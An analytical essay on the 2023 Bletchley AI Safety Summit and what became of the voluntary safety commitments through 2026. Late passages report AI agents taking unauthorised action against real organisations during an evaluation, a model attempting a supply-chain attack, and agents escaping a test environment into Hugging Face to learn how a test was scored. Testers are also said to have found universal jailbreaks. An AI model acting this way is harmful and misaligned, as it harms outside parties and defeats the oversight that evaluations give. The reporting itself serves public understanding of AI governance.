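Martha Bennett, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web that the Declaration would have no real impact on how governments regulate AI, and that the countries would not have agreed to it if it had contained any meaningful detail. She still thought it was important that they had shown a willingness to cooperate. Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit* similarly called the meeting both a success and a missed opportunity.

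Bennett's conclusion did not depend on any view about extinction or the companies' motives, and Leahy had said much the same when he told TIME that policy was made elsewhere. She said the EU's AI Act, the G7 code of conduct and Biden's order had more substance. The order, which Biden had signed two days before the summit, required companies to notify the US government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. A government could therefore already impose a duty on frontier developers, at least within its own borders, while the UK was still asking them for promises.

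### The government's defence

Sunak said the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). He thought they showed that governments had the will and the ability to control the technology. He did not want to rush into regulation before the government fully understood AI, and binding rules had not been among the summit's aims. He also warned against being "alarmist", but said there was a case for believing that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

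Sunak's case for waiting is stronger against some proposals than others. A regulator that has to decide whether a model is safe needs tests that did not exist in 2023. A duty to report large training runs or a cap on compute would require much less, though officials would still have to guess where to set the cap. Ana Valdivia, an Oxford lecturer, noted that Sunak called legislation premature even though the summaries of the roundtables pointed strongly towards legislation.

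His colleagues defended the summit mainly as diplomacy. BusinessCloud reported that Donelan called the Declaration the start of a global effort to build public trust and said no country could face the risks alone. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, told journalists it was remarkable to have brought in China, secured two more summits and won 28 countries' support within ten weeks of announcing the event. Hogarth announced four "wins": agreement on the risks, government testing, partnerships with other countries and the next summits. He overstated the first. He said it had once been controversial to suggest that AI's capabilities could be outstripping its safety, and that 28 countries now agreed AI "poses significant risks". The countries' statement is milder, and people could accept it while rejecting the suggestion that capabilities could be outstripping safety.

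### Independent defenders

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gave the fullest defence from outside the government. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the alternative to the summit was nothing, rather than a better summit. Governments had failed to hold such a conversation in the early days of the internet, he wrote, and people were still suffering cyberattacks as a result. He thought "summit" may have been the wrong word for what was really a conference, because it led people to expect a binding text. That matches Leahy's remark about groundwork.

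Martin's "nothing" is an exaggeration, because the American order and the G7 code would have existed anyway, but neither included China. Unlike Leahy, he considered extinction a remote possibility. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that criminals used every day. But he shared the worry about capture, and listed it among the three challenges left over from Bletchley.

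Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called the declaration an important step in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* and welcomed its request for transparency from developers. His group had also analysed the policies that six companies published before the summit, and found that they lacked key details. He wanted academics, civil society and governments to provide outside oversight, and hoped for agreement on international standards and monitoring at the next summit. Bengio similarly told DW that the meeting was a "historic moment" because governments had begun to take the risks seriously, but he wanted companies to prove their models safe before being allowed to build them. Like Leahy, he evidently praised the summit without being satisfied with voluntary promises.

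Much of the disagreement came from people's different hopes for the summit. Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had helped run a workshop three months earlier on what the summit should try to accomplish. Its aims included joint statements, the beginnings of new institutions, commitments from companies and further meetings, and Heim judged that the summit had met them. Miotti and Wasil had asked for an agreement to limit development, which the summit did not produce. Both sets of aims were public before the event.

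### What the companies said

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, came closest to answering Leahy's demand for a moratorium. At a press conference he disagreed with those calling for a pause, and said there was no evidence that models of GPT-4's size presented any significant catastrophic harm. But he did not rule one out. He expected companies to build models 10, 100 and even 1,000 times larger within three or four years, and said people would have to consider a pause very seriously "over the next five years or so".

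Suleyman and Leahy disagreed more about when to stop than about whether stopping could ever be right. Suleyman would wait for signs of danger in larger models, but Leahy thought that by then it might be too late. Suleyman did not say who would decide to stop or how anyone would enforce the decision.

The other company leaders mostly welcomed the AI Safety Institute. In the statements that Mowshowitz collected, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it could advance the science of measuring risks, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that developing robust safety tests would take a collective effort. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it could promote independent evaluation. Nick Clegg of Meta said he looked forward to working with it on "effective and workable benchmarks". None of them said in these statements that his company would delay a model if the institute found a problem.

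They all welcomed the institute but disagreed widely about the risks of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the May statement on extinction, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that AI safety was "rife with wild speculations" and hoped the institute would replace them with hard data. Both sides could support a body that measured risks but had no power to act on them. Their disagreement also weakens any account of capture in which the industry acted as one.

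Not all the companies had opposed regulation. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that regulation was essential, and suggested licensing AI systems above a certain level of capability. Pringle presented this as a point of agreement with Leahy. Liu and Kak would have seen the proposal as a way for large companies to protect themselves.

Nobody at these companies appears to have replied to Leahy by name. Suleyman addressed everyone who wanted a pause, and the others commented on a new institution. The government had answered Leahy's October interview with its remark about a "global conversation", but Sunak, Donelan and Clifford defended the summit against critics in general.

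## What became of the voluntary promises, 2024 to 2026

The companies' two main promises around the Bletchley summit were to let governments test their next models and to publish safety policies and follow them. Testing began and found serious faults, but both a company and the US government have since shown that they can withhold a model from British testers. Most of the leading developers also published policies, but in February 2026 Anthropic removed the central commitment from the best known of them.

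### Testing before release

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) announced that it had begun testing models before release. But in April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given it pre-release access. Both accounts can be true if only one or two companies cooperated at first.

Access improved later in the year. In June Anthropic let the institute test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart, which was housed at the US standards agency, NIST. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and later OpenAI's o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they had only "a limited period" to test the upgraded Claude. They published their findings four weeks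 after its release, so outsiders could not have used them to object beforehand, though Anthropic may have seen the results sooner.

Google was less cooperative in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models, but according to TIME, it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March. This conflicted with the UK government's summary of the Bletchley agreement, but not with the looser joint statement.

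Anthropic gave the institute a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that autumn. In April 2026 the company gave it Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. No other government body outside the United States received the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

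The arrangement faltered in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision worried officials, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until American agencies had examined them. Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had just launched two GPT-6 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), a senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the same policy might explain Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1.

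The Trump administration soon allowed American developers to give the UK early access again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day interruption exposed a weakness in the original agreement, which left each government to arrange the evaluation of models developed in its own country. Since American firms build most of the leading models, the UK depends on both their goodwill and Washington's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

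### What the testing achieved

The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. In spring 2026 its testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They report such faults to the company, which tries to fix them. This is a practical benefit of voluntary testing, and an adversarial regulator might not get the same cooperation.

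The institute has also influenced other governments. Ten more countries have set up similar bodies, and several of them use Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge the institute "highly effective" and think the decision to create it looks wiser as time passes.

The institute can test a model without the developer's permission if the model's weights are public. No Chinese developer joined the testing agreement, but several publish their models' weights. In July 2026 the institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such a test can warn a government about what is coming, but only after anyone can download the model.

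The institute can find faults in a model, but it has no regulatory power to stop a release. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, The New York Times reported, and Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are all on the market. The institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, far more than its American counterpart, but companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. It also keeps much of its research private, so the public cannot easily judge how companies respond to it.

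Testing has itself created dangers. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, when a check before release cannot catch them. It nevertheless said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on best practice.

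### The companies' safety policies

The policies that companies published for Bletchley had large gaps. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the government's 42-point outline and found that none met every standard. He wrote in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that Meta and Amazon received lower grades than the others. No company had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios or allowed outside scrutiny of its training data. The lack of prepared responses supports Miotti and Wasil's complaint about how companies respond to dangerous models. The outline was optional, so companies that fell short of it did not break a promise.

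Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was closer to what Leahy wanted than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but each company would set its own threshold and decide whether it had crossed it.

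Companies only partly complied. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, while the number of signatories had grown to twenty. The twelve included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so most frontier companies had published something, though xAI's was only a draft.

The signatories had also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain any part that governments played in testing. Google published a short document with a brief section on safety 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. A detailed one followed on 28 April 2025, but it did not name the outside testers. A senior Google manager explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", though Google had already offered the model to all its free users. In August, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians,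 accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute had been among its testers. It did eventually publish a substantial safety assessment, but people had already been using the model for a month. The government could do little. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records a written question from that July, to which the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She also pointed to the institute's continuing discussions with developers. Google was not alone. TIME noted that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation.

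### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the most important change to a company policy in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally as part of the third version of its responsible scaling policy. Its stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

This argument has some merit, since a company that stops alone may achieve little. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in September 2023, when it also had competitors and adopted the pause commitment anyway. The change also exposes a weakness in Hubinger's case for promises about future models, because a company can withdraw them as those models get nearer.

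That August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework, in one of its models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed models against those ratings. Bilge (2026), in the ControlAI post *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cited both events as evidence that nobody was ready for more powerful systems. The break-up does not prove that OpenAI abandoned the assessments, since other staff could take them over, but outsiders could not make the company keep the team.

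### The later summits

Safety became a smaller part of the meetings that followed Seoul. At France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The US and the UK declined to sign the closing statement. India's AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, focused on access to AI and its uses in development. The countries that had met at Bletchley to discuss catastrophic risk kept meeting, but agreed no limits on frontier AI.

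On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute, in a letter he had asked it to publish, wrote that it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This went well beyond what 28 countries endorsed at Bletchley in 2023.

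Burnham wants the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027, to adopt another international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. Three years after Bletchley, the UK was still making requests of the developers. But Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

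### What became law

Governments elsewhere have turned parts of the voluntary policies into legal duties, as Hubinger and Amodei had hoped in 2023.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
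| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Meet similar duties and undergo an independent audit every year |

These laws partly address the complaint that nobody enforced the policies. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own published framework breaks the law. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, though that is a small sum for the developers it covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois audits go further because an outside party will check whether the developer has done what it said. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described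 the audit requirement as the first in any state.

The laws mostly require disclosure and checking, though. Under the California law, a developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore remove a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, and still comply.

The EU's law comes closest to giving a regulator the power to stop a model, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one that poses serious risks. The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, ten times the cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but does not prohibit the model. None of the four laws limits how powerful a model a company may build, so none amounts to Leahy's moratorium.

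The UK has no equivalent law. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in 2024, had said while campaigning that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 ministers had reportedly delayed their plans to align with the Trump administration. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham's government intends to pass, would help essential services, data centres and managed IT providers withstand attacks, including those that use AI. It would not regulate the development of frontier models.

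### Leahy's position in 2026

Leahy now campaigns full time. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture, the company he ran, was winding down and that he was becoming US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

Leahy has reworded his demand. In 2023 he wanted a moratorium on developing AGI and a cap on compute. In *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), an August interview, he now argues that superintelligence should be illegal everywhere and calls it "an adversary" rather than a weapon or tool. On this view a country gains nothing by building it first, because the system would destroy whoever built it. If governments accepted that, they would have a selfish reason to observe a ban. Such a ban is easier to explain to a legislator than a compute cap set as a number of operations, but harder to apply, because officials would have to recognise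 a superintelligence before anyone had finished building it.

In the same interview, Leahy cited that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to support his case. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the platform's systems, and Leahy said they did this to steal the answers to a test. METR investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This corrects a detail, but his larger point still holds because the agents attacked another company without permission and coordinated to do it.

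The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 UK parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary who had also signed the letter about Gemini. However, binding rules are a weaker demand than Leahy's full position, and the laws in California and New York would satisfy some versions of that demand.

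Some of the people Leahy criticised have also moved towards supporting government control over the speed of AI development. In September 2026 Amodei called on governments to "pace the frontier", in the same month that his company withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers. He has since outlined a plan for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Both men now want governments to restrain the whole industry, but a speed limit would let companies keep building more capable systems, while Leahy wants to make the most capable ones illegal.
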